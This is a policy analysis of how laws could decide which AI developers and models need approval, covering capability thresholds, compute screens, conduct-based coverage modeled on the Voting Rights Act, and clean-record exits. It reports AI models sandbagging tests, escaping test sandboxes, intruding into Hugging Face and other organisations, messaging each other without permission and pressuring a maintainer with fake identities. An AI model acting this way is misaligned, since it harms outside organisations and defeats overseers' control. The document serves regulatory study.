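Section 3(a) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from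 AI developers, but several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check.

#### The EU's power to designate

The EU AI Act uses its 10^25 compute threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers a model's benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, size and training data.

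The Commission also considers how widely people use the model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Designation therefore depends on more than ability, and no particular score triggers it. This lets the Commission respond to unexpected developments, such as a cheap but powerful model, but developers can't easily predict its decision.

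#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give "particular weight" to whether a model could do the things developers must report, such as resist shutdown or help people make weapons they otherwise couldn't.

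The bill doesn't require developers to submit models for testing, so the Secretary would have to classify models using voluntary tests and public information. The bill also covers a company that fine-tunes a covered model so that it meets a threshold. Read literally, this wording leaves out a company that fine-tunes an uncovered model past a threshold. The Secretary could probably still bring that company under the bill by designating the new model, because the bill also covers anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model.

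The reports would be a poor basis for an approval system because the bill generally forbids governments from using them to regulate the developer that sent them. Officials could still use them to respond to a risk. The restriction should make developers more willing to report, but Congress would have to change it for a report of a dangerous new ability to trigger a review.

#### The developers' own levels

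The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

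OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber in February 2026, as a precaution. It judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Under OpenAI's rules, even a model at the highest danger level may still be released, but with stronger safeguards.

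Anthropic's CB-1 level covers known chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 covers new ones that could do far more damage. Anthropic began guarding against a risk similar to CB-1 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

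A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses that the company had updated its thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Such changes may be justified, since the original wording was often a guess about models that did not yet exist. But if a law used a company's own thresholds to decide coverage, the company could exempt itself by rewriting them.

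### Why test results are hard to rely on

#### Effort and tools

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds on each task in 10% of its attempts, it will score about 10% with one attempt per task and about 65% with ten (1 − 0.9^10), which would put it above a threshold of 60%. Ten attempts may be the more realistic test, because an attacker who can see whether an exploit works will keep trying.

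Better tools can also raise a model's score after the official test. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting and access to tools, and found that most improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A threshold therefore means little unless the rules also specify the tools, time, number of attempts and budget. Even then, officials would need to retest some models as the tools improved.

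#### Hidden ability

Some models may perform worse on tests than they could. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still doing well on ordinary questions. This shows that models can fail selectively when told to, but not that they do so unprompted. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the ability.

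That is encouraging for officials, but only if the developer lets them train the model and they have good demonstrations of the dangerous task. It is also uncertain whether the method would work on a model that was resisting it. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

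A low score can also result from a deliberate safety measure. While training these models, Anthropic limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI research, such as improving the design of language models. It says they perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold would reward this kind of restraint. But if the weights leaked or the developer published them, someone else might be able to train the missing skill back in.

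#### Chance

Scores vary by luck as well. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 60%, and a model would solve 65% of all tasks of this kind. Its score has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100), or about 4.8 percentage points, so the threshold is only about one standard error below the true rate. The model will score below the threshold about 15% of the time. (The exact figure is 12.5% if a score of exactly 60 counts as covered, and 17% if it doesn't.)

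With 400 tasks, the chance of this mistake falls to about 2%, and with 1,000 tasks, to about 0.05%. But even with 1,000 tasks, a model with a true rate of 61% would score below the threshold about a quarter of the time. These figures assume the tasks are independent. If many of them depend on the same skill, a test of 1,000 tasks may be no more precise than a much smaller one.

Because a model can score below its true rate by chance, officials could cover every model that scores at least 52 out of 100. They would then miss a model with a true rate of 60% only about 4% of the time, but would cover a model with a true rate of 50% about 38% of the time. Retests would make coverage easier to avoid. If the developer of the 65% model could demand two more tests on new tasks and keep the lowest score, the model's chance of avoiding coverage would rise from 15% to about 39%.

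#### Tests that become too easy

Mythos 5.2 missed only about 190 of the flaws in Anthropic's benchmark, so even a later model that was far better at finding flaws could score at most 10.4 percentage points higher. Mozilla's experience suggests that a model can still improve a lot in practice when benchmark scores are this high. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, when scanning Firefox.

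A benchmark that has become too easy can still show that a model is above a threshold. But nearly every new model will eventually be above it, and the authority will then have to review them all or raise the threshold. Whether to raise it depends on why the authority set it. If hospitals cannot yet defend themselves against a kind of attack, the tenth model that can carry it out is still dangerous, but blocking that model may do little good if criminals already have the other nine.

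The EU partly avoids this problem by comparing models with the most advanced ones, so its threshold rises automatically. The White House's unpublished framework similarly covers "state-of-the-art" models. But under a relative threshold, a model could drop out of coverage just because a competitor released a better one.

Official thresholds can also fall behind quickly. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first model at the High level in cybersecurity and its first at the Critical level. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months, less time than Moran's bill would give the Commerce Secretary to set the first thresholds.

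#### Dangers that nobody measured

The federal benchmark covers only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify as a "covered frontier model" under the order. Biological misuse is already a practical concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).

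Even within cybersecurity, the chosen tasks may miss an important ability, such as finding weaknesses in cryptography. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Finding a weakness in a cipher can be a mathematical discovery, and a test of finding programming mistakes might not reveal that ability. The NSA has expertise in cryptography and may have included it in the benchmark, but outsiders can't check because the benchmark is classified.

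A test of ability can also miss how a model tends to behave. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine them. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so its low figure probably reflects better behaviour rather than less skill. An authority worried about criminals should care more about the model's skill, while one worried about loss of control needs to measure both skill and behaviour.

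### Published and secret thresholds

Developers can plan around a threshold only if they know what it is. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) gives the main security reason for keeping it secret, which is that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, and it avoids publishing tasks that might involve unrepaired flaws.

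These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but not to hide everything else. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export controls have long used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. An exporter can look up the threshold to see whether its product needs a licence. Officials can also revise a published threshold. Between 2000 and 2002, they raised the limit on computer exports to countries such as China and Russia from 28 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations a second.

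The precedent applies only in part, because an engineer can read key length from a product's design but has to run a test to learn a model's cyber ability. Publishing a threshold of "60% on a secret test" would not tell a developer whether its model met it. Officials could instead describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. They could also publish old test tasks with sample scores, and let developers run the secret test in a government facility that returned only the result.

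De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of ability that matter, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. She argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. Complete secrecy also makes favouritism easier, since outsiders couldn't tell if the NSA applied a stricter threshold to a company that officials disliked. Outsiders also have little other public evidence to compare with the agency's decisions. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing office in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

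### Using compute to decide which models to test

An authority can't know whether a model is above a capability threshold until someone has tested it. Under the federal order, developers volunteer their models. A top NSA official said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Universities, hobbyists and companies produce far more models than any agency could test carefully, so a compulsory system would need a way to choose which ones to test.

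A two-stage law would use compute to decide which models need testing, and would require approval only for those that score above a capability threshold. Developers would know before training a model whether to expect a test. De Mooy favours a similar combination because she regards compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk".

Suppose 40 new models a year exceed the compute threshold, and six of them also exceed the capability threshold. Testing takes seven days and approval takes another 30. The 34 less capable models are delayed by seven days each and the other six by 37 days each, for a total of 460 days. If all 40 needed a 30-day approval instead of testing, the total would be 1,200 days.

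The compute threshold in this design can be fairly low, because a harmless model above it is delayed by only a week. A high threshold would let more dangerous models skip the tests. If 90% of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the tests catch 80% of those, the system catches 72% of dangerous models. Even perfect tests would raise that to only 90%. A model like DeepSeek's V3 would not be tested under any of the existing compute thresholds. Officials would therefore also need the power to test a smaller model when they had credible evidence of danger, much as the EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission.

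The authority could save effort by starting with a short test. If a model scored 20 out of 100 against a threshold of 60, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the developer could go ahead with the release. A model that scored between 50 and 70 would get a longer test. The authority could treat updates the same way, giving a short test after each significant change and a full one only if the score had clearly risen.

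Developers already accept some outside testing, which suggests that the first stage is practical. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the two stages do not solve the measurement problems. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have a strong reason to want a low score, so the authority would have to run the elicitation itself or hire an evaluator that the developer did not choose.

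## Coverage by past conduct

Under *conduct-based coverage*, a developer has to seek approval because it has broken a rule or lost control of a model. Rules based on computing power, revenue or test scores can cover a developer before anything has gone wrong. A company's record can reveal things that no test of a model measures, such as whether the company notices and fixes its own accidents. Companies with good records would also avoid the delay of seeking approval. The US Voting Rights Act applied this approach to election rules for almost fifty years.

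### The formula in the Voting Rights Act

Before 1965, several Southern states used literacy tests and similar devices to keep Black citizens from voting. In Mississippi, only 6.4% of Black people of voting age had registered. The federal government could sue, but preparing a single case could take 6,000 hours, and a state that lost often adopted a new device. Congress therefore made the places with the worst records ask permission before changing their voting rules.

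Section 4(b) of the *Voting Rights Act of 1965* covered a state or county that met two conditions. It had to have a "test or device", such as a literacy test or a requirement to prove good moral character, on 1 November 1964. Also, either fewer than 50% of its voting-age residents were registered on that date, or fewer than 50% voted in the 1964 presidential election. In the form used for the AI developer formulas, the rule is test AND (registration < 50% OR turnout < 50%). This formula covered six whole states, 39 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona. In 1970 and 1975, Congress extended it to places that met similar conditions in 1968 or 1972.

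Officials could check these facts without relying on a state's honesty, because the tests were in public rules and the Census Bureau could estimate how many people voted. No court could review the officials' findings.

Under section 5, a covered place could not change any voting rule until the Attorney General or a panel of three federal judges in Washington approved the change. The place had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of racial discrimination. But a change could take effect if the Attorney General did not object within 60 days, a period he could extend by asking for more information. Unlike current drug law, the Act therefore treated silence as approval. The government could still sue over the change later.

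Section 3(c) can extend the approval requirement to places outside the formula. If a federal court finds that a state or county has violated the constitutional right to vote, the judge can require approval of its new voting rules for as long as the judge thinks appropriate.

### Why the Supreme Court struck down the formula

Congress renewed the Act in 1982 and 2006 without updating the election data. In *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down section 4(b) by five votes to four. By then, literacy tests had been illegal nationwide for about 40 years. In Mississippi, the white registration rate was 63.2 percentage points above the Black rate in 1965 but 3.8 points below it in 2004. The Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of section 5 and 0.16% in the decade before the 2006 renewal. Section 5 is still law, but it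 has no effect until Congress writes a new formula.

The Court relied partly on the "equal sovereignty" of the states and on their constitutional power to run elections. Companies have neither, and Congress often regulates one kind of business more strictly than another. Courts normally uphold economic rules if Congress had any rational basis for them, so an outdated formula for AI developers might survive a similar challenge, unless the law restricted speech.

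The Court also said that "current burdens" must be justified by "current needs". That is good advice for any formula, even where the Constitution doesn't require it. AI developers' records could go out of date much faster than voting records. For example, Mythos 5.2 broke the limits of its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. An incident involving Mythos 5 might be weak evidence about a model that Anthropic wants to release in 2028. A rolling period, such as the past 24 months, would drop old incidents automatically. But Congress would still have to review which kinds of incidents count, because some that matter now might become irrelevant, as literacy tests did.

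Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress could keep section 5 to prevent backsliding. Its defenders thought the law had caused some of the good behaviour. The majority replied that this argument would justify the law forever, because supporters could credit the law for any clean record. Officials would have the same problem with an AI developer that had no incidents while it needed approval, because they could not easily tell whether the company had improved or the rule had restrained it.

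### Repeat violations in Anthropic's framework

A developer's record doesn't affect whether the state AI laws or the FRONTIER Act apply to it. In Anthropic's June framework, the record matters for enforcement, which would apply only to developers the law already covered. A government agency could stop a developer from deploying further covered models until it had corrected a violation. For example, if a company released a model without the required independent evaluation, the agency could block its next model until the evaluation was complete. Fines would rise with repeated violations.

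A model could break into another company's computers without causing any of the four violations on Anthropic's list. The developer might not even have to report the attack as a "critical safety incident". That category covers theft of a model's weights or malicious tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

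One of the framework's optional safeguards would also make it difficult to cover developers based on their past conduct. It would require the same standards for equally capable models and forbid disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's capabilities or evaluation record. An agency could then hardly require approval for one company's model because of an old accident while exempting a rival's equally capable model. Anthropic proposed this safeguard a month before it discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

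### A sample formula and the record of 2026

A hypothetical law might require approval for each release by any developer whose model had made one unauthorised intrusion into a real system in 24 months. The events of 2026 can be used to test this rule.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. In an update to its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also entered one account on each of four other services. In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential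 Data*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had entered three organisations' systems (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

The evidence about Meta is weaker. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta's agents also reached an outside organisation's systems, and that the three companies have disclosed five cases. Anthropic's first three cases and the attack on Hugging Face account for four, so the fifth is presumably Meta's. An authority would need better evidence than a news summary before requiring Meta to get approval for its releases.

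One case relevant to Google came in October, when the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task involving a mathematics benchmark. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* on the Russian site andreyex.ru.

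| Developer | Events in 2026 | Covered by the sample formula? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, four accounts on other services, four Australian government websites | Yes |
| Anthropic | Four disclosed intrusions | Yes |
| Meta | Apparently one intrusion | Yes, if the report is right |
| Google | Failed attempts on Epoch AI's website, by agents that reportedly used Gemini | Not on this case alone |

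These results depend heavily on who looked for incidents. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations Claude entered had not noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its records, it might have appeared to have had no incidents. Under the Voting Rights Act, by contrast, the Census Bureau measured turnout everywhere, whether or not a state wanted it to.

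Some intrusions also can't be matched to a company. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI companies had disclosed intrusions by their agents into Indian organisations, and that none of the organisations had detected them. The agency did not name the companies, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). A fair law would first have to require every developer to search its test records the same way and report the results to the authority, especially since conduct-based coverage gives companies a motive to hide incidents.

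Companies that test more will tend to have more accidents. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If every developer had that rate and each run were independent, a company that did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of at least one intrusion, while a company that did 100,000 would have about a 99% chance. The authority could use intrusions per run instead of total intrusions, but a developer could then lower its rate by running thousands of harmless tests.

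A rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The attack might still justify reviewing OpenAI's products if poor control of tests predicts poor safeguards on released models, but nobody has established that it does. Requiring approval for dangerous tests would address such incidents more directly.

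### Near misses and severity

OpenAI had several near misses before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The agents began leaving messages for one another without permission on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The agents gained administrator access to a software server on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the server, but the agents had found another way onto the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. If the formula had counted unauthorised internet access, it could have covered OpenAI 46 days before the break-in, provided that someone had reported the access.

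One reason to count near misses is that they may have failed only because of the victim's defences. The agents that failed to break into Epoch AI's website might have succeeded against a less secure one. But failed attempts can be hard to trace. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, found apparent hacking attempts on Canada's national archives in May and June. The attempts were consistent with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

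Counts also vary with the definition of an incident. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations.

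A compromise would require developers to report all near misses but count them towards coverage only if the developer failed to fix the cause. The Voting Rights Act has a similar exception for places that had used discriminatory tests. It applies if incidents of such use were few, officials corrected them promptly and effectively, no effects remained and there was no reasonable probability of recurrence.

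Anthropic could make a reasonable case for such an exception. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. But the earliest intrusions dated from April, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, so the company had missed them for about three months. OpenAI's case would be weaker, because its agents escaped again within days of the July repair. California alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security.

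The authority could also give more weight to serious incidents. OpenAI distinguishes a "platform-level compromise", like the one at Hugging Face, from access to individual accounts. The authority could, for instance, count 10 points for a platform-level compromise and 2 for access to an individual account, and require approval once a developer has 10 points. OpenAI's July attack would then score 18, with 10 for Hugging Face and 8 for the four accounts. Anthropic's four intrusions would score 8 if they were all account-level and 40 if they were all platform-level. Anthropic's coverage would therefore depend on how its intrusions were classified, so an independent body, not the developer, should classify incidents.

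The weights should also reflect the purpose of the law. In India, agents read personal data and confidential business records, but apparently only by using access people had left exposed. The attack on Hugging Face took much more skill, yet Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The Indian cases may be more serious for the purpose of compensation, but the attack on Hugging Face is more worrying as evidence of what a future model could do, which matters more in deciding whether to require approval.

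### Contractors, mergers and new entrants

Anthropic blamed its first three incidents on badly configured test environments that another company had supplied, but said it was fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone" (*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Mexico Business News). If a formula ignored contractors' mistakes, developers could avoid coverage by sending their riskiest tests to contractors.

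But if the rule counted everything a model did anywhere, an outsider's careless experiment could make the developer need approval. Trajectory Labs, not Google, ran the test that affected Epoch AI. Government tests can also cause incidents. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. The fairest rule might be to count a test against the developer if the developer ran it, paid for it or could have stopped it. Anthropic's first three cases would then count against it, and the Epoch AI case would probably not count against Google.

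Mergers create a similar difficulty. If a record belonged only to one legal entity, a company could move its models to a new subsidiary and start with a clean record. If the record passed to every affiliate, a large company that bought a start-up with one old incident would need approval for all its own models. That might discourage well-run companies from taking over badly run ones. Congress could instead attach the record to the weights, staff and computer systems involved in the incident. The buyer would then need approval only for models it built with them.

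A new developer has no record at all, so a formula based only on conduct would not cover it, however dangerous its first model was. Congress could combine conduct with a capability threshold:

Covered = capability above the threshold AND (an intrusion in the past 24 months OR less than 24 months working at that level)

New developers would then need approval until they had built up a record. This would be hard on start-ups and favour established companies that had avoided accidents partly by luck. The requirement could instead end sooner, once an independent evaluator had inspected the newcomer's security and test systems.

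### Fairness to named firms

Congress could name the companies it wanted to cover instead of using the formula, but the Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, laws that punish particular people without a trial. When the Supreme Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), it said this ban protects individuals and private groups, not states. AI developers might therefore have a defence that Southern states lacked. However, a law can burden a named company without punishing it. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using products from the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, because the law's purpose was to protect government computers. An AI developer would have a stronger case than Kaspersky did, because needing permission for every release is a much greater burden than losing government customers.

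Legislators can also target companies without naming them. In *Shelby County*, the government's lawyers argued that Congress had first identified the places to cover and then found criteria to describe them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence because the criteria had to be relevant to the problem. Anyone who drafted the sample formula in December 2026 would know that it covered OpenAI and Anthropic. That doesn't make it unfair, since intrusions are clearly relevant to safety. But the administration's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to watch for criteria that make sense only as a way to reach one company.

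The approach in section 3(c) would avoid some of these problems. If a court found that a developer had broken a safety law, the judge could require the developer to get approval for its releases, or its most dangerous tests, for a fixed period. The developer could dispute the facts, and coverage would not depend on a general formula that could go out of date.

This remedy could matter much more to a developer than a fine. California is asking for an injunction against OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000 for the two defendants together. But the remedy requires a lawsuit, and Congress adopted the voting formula because lawsuits were too slow. Suing five or ten frontier developers is more practical than suing hundreds of counties, but a company could release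 several new models before a judge decided the case.

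## Leaving coverage after a clean record

A developer may need approval because of an intrusion in 2026, its size, or its models' abilities. That requirement can end when the developer falls below a size threshold, when the law expires, when officials find that a model is no longer dangerous, or when the developer has gone long enough without a violation. Only the last of these rewards developers for being careful, but it is also the hardest to design, because a few years without an accident are weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

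### Falling below a size threshold

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, recalculates each developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months on the first day of every month. Suppose a company in the bill's "large" tier has spent $50 million a month on AI for years, or $1.8 billion in any 36 months, and stops at the end of December 2027. On 1 May 2029, the window still includes 20 months of spending, totaling exactly $1 billion, which is enough to keep the company in the tier. The company leaves the tier on 1 June 2029, 17 months after it stopped spending. A company that had spent $2.5 billion a month would need 33 months without spending to leave the top tier.

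A developer can also leave a tier earlier or later than this by failing the revenue test, because it has to meet both tests to stay. A developer that withdrew its products and used its best models only internally would drop out of the large tier after three years without revenue, even if it had doubled its AI spending. A rule based on size can therefore stop covering a developer while its models are becoming more dangerous.

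The lowest tier has no time window. A company is a frontier developer if it "has trained" a model above the compute threshold, so a car maker that trained one such model in 2026 would still be a frontier developer in 2040 unless officials had raised the threshold. Its duties would be light if it never released another model.

A developer returns to the higher tiers automatically in the first month that it meets both tests again. The bill gives developers 90 days to publish a safety framework after they "first qualify" as large, so a returning developer would probably not get a second grace period. A company close to the line could move in and out several times a year. Congress could prevent that by requiring a company to stay below the line for, say, six months in a row before it leaves.

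### Expiry dates and findings about a model

The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, while the testing programme in S.2938 would end after seven years. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, but they can renew it. Congress expected the approval rules in the Voting Rights Act to last five years, but it kept renewing them, and they stayed in force for 48. An expiry date also releases careless developers on the same day as careful ones.

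Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must lift an emergency order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary refuses, the developer can apply again, but the Secretary can reject the new application summarily unless it rests largely on new facts. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model that the European Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can similarly ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

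A model can become less dangerous without changing. If power companies repair the flaws it can find, it can do less damage than it could on the day of its release. But a finding that a model has become less dangerous removes only that model from coverage. The developer's next model may be more dangerous, and officials would have to assess it separately.

### The Voting Rights Act's bailout

The best-documented way to leave coverage through good conduct is the *bailout*, which let a state or county free itself from the Voting Rights Act's approval requirement. In 1965, a covered place had to show a federal court in Washington that it had not used a voting test to discriminate in the previous five years. As Phillips, Corry and colleagues (2013) explain in *Brief of Amici Curiae Jurisdictions That Have Bailed Out*, the Act had itself suspended the tests, so every covered place would have qualified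 after five years, whatever else it did. Congress lengthened the period to ten years in 1970 and to 17 in 1975.

Some places left coverage early and later came under it again. Elmore County, Idaho, left in 1966, came under the Act again through the 1970 formula, and left a second time in 1984. A court released three New York City counties in 1972 and restored their coverage two years later.

In 1982 Congress replaced the old condition with a longer list, which took effect in August 1984. According to the Justice Department's *Section 4 Of The Voting Rights Act*, an applicant had to show that for ten years it had:

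- used no discriminatory voting test;
- submitted every voting change for approval before using it;
- received no objection from the Attorney General and no refusal from the court;
- lost no lawsuit over voting discrimination, and settled none by giving up a discriminatory practice;
- had no federal examiners sent to register its voters.

The applicant also could not have a discrimination lawsuit pending. Besides a clean record, it had to show "constructive efforts" to end intimidation and widen access to voting. Every city, town and school district inside a county had to meet the same conditions. Shelby County, which brought the case that ended the formula, could not have qualified, because the Attorney General had objected in 2008 to changes made by Calera, a city within it.

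#### Who left

For years almost nobody used the new procedure. The first judgment under it came in October 1997, for the city of Fairfax, Virginia. The Justice Department lists 18 judgments by the end of 2008, all for places in Virginia, although more than 12,000 local governments needed approval.

One reason was a narrow reading of who could apply. Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One, a small Texas body with an elected board, had to get federal approval for changes to its elections, though nobody had ever found discrimination in them. The government argued that the district could not seek a bailout because it did not register voters. In June 2009 the Supreme Court disagreed and opened bailouts to every political subdivision. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court wrote that the government's reading had made the bailout "all but a nullity".

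The district left coverage that November. Courts granted another 23 bailout judgments by May 2013, so they granted more in under four years than in the previous 25 years. Some judgments released many governments at once, such as the one for Merced County, California, and about 84 smaller bodies. In her *Shelby County* dissent, Justice Ginsburg counted nearly 200 governments released in total. That is under 2% of the places covered, and no whole state ever left under the 1982 rules.

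People disagreed about why so few places had left coverage. Shelby County's lawyers said the procedure was too burdensome and expensive. Phillips and colleagues, who represented places that had succeeded, put the cost at about $5,000, including staff time. They added that applicants who had forgotten to submit a minor change could usually submit it late and continue. Ginsburg wrote that the Justice Department had agreed to every application from an eligible place since 1984. This suggests that few places applied, not that officials turned many away. KVPR's *Communities Find Relief From Voting Rights Act* (2012) likewise reported that only a fraction had asked.

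The Court's ruling may not fully explain the rise after 2009, because an authority that fears losing its powers has a reason to make leaving coverage look easy. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Bailout Bait and Switch* accused the Justice Department of using bailouts in a last attempt to save the approval requirement, whose constitutionality the Court had just questioned.

AI developers would probably be more eager than counties to apply to leave coverage. A rural county might change its voting rules once a year and lose little by seeking approval first, while a developer could lose weeks on every release. But an exit that required a ten-year clean record would be almost useless to developers. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and no developer can start its record until the law exists. Legislators would be under pressure to choose a shorter period.

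### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each release has the same chance, *p*, of causing a serious incident, and the releases are independent. The chance of *n* releases without an incident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 26%, ten clean releases would happen about 5% of the time (0.74^10), so at the usual 95% confidence, ten clean releases rule out only rates above 26%. For *n* clean releases, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

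| Releases without an incident | Highest rate still compatible with the record | Time needed at ten releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 years |
| 299 | 1.0% | 30 years |

Even the last row gives little reassurance if the incident is a catastrophe. A clean record is therefore useful evidence only about smaller and more frequent failures, such as a model getting onto the internet without permission.

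A clean record is better at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Suppose half of developers are careful and have a 2% chance of an incident per release, and the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. A developer with ten clean releases is then about 70% likely to be careful, and one with 30 is about 93% likely to be. The rule would still make mistakes, because about 35% of the careless developers would get through ten releases without an incident, and about 45% of the careful ones would have at least one incident in 30.

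These figures assume that somebody notices every incident, but Anthropic did not notice every one at first. If a developer detects only half of its incidents, ten releases with no known incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to 52%.

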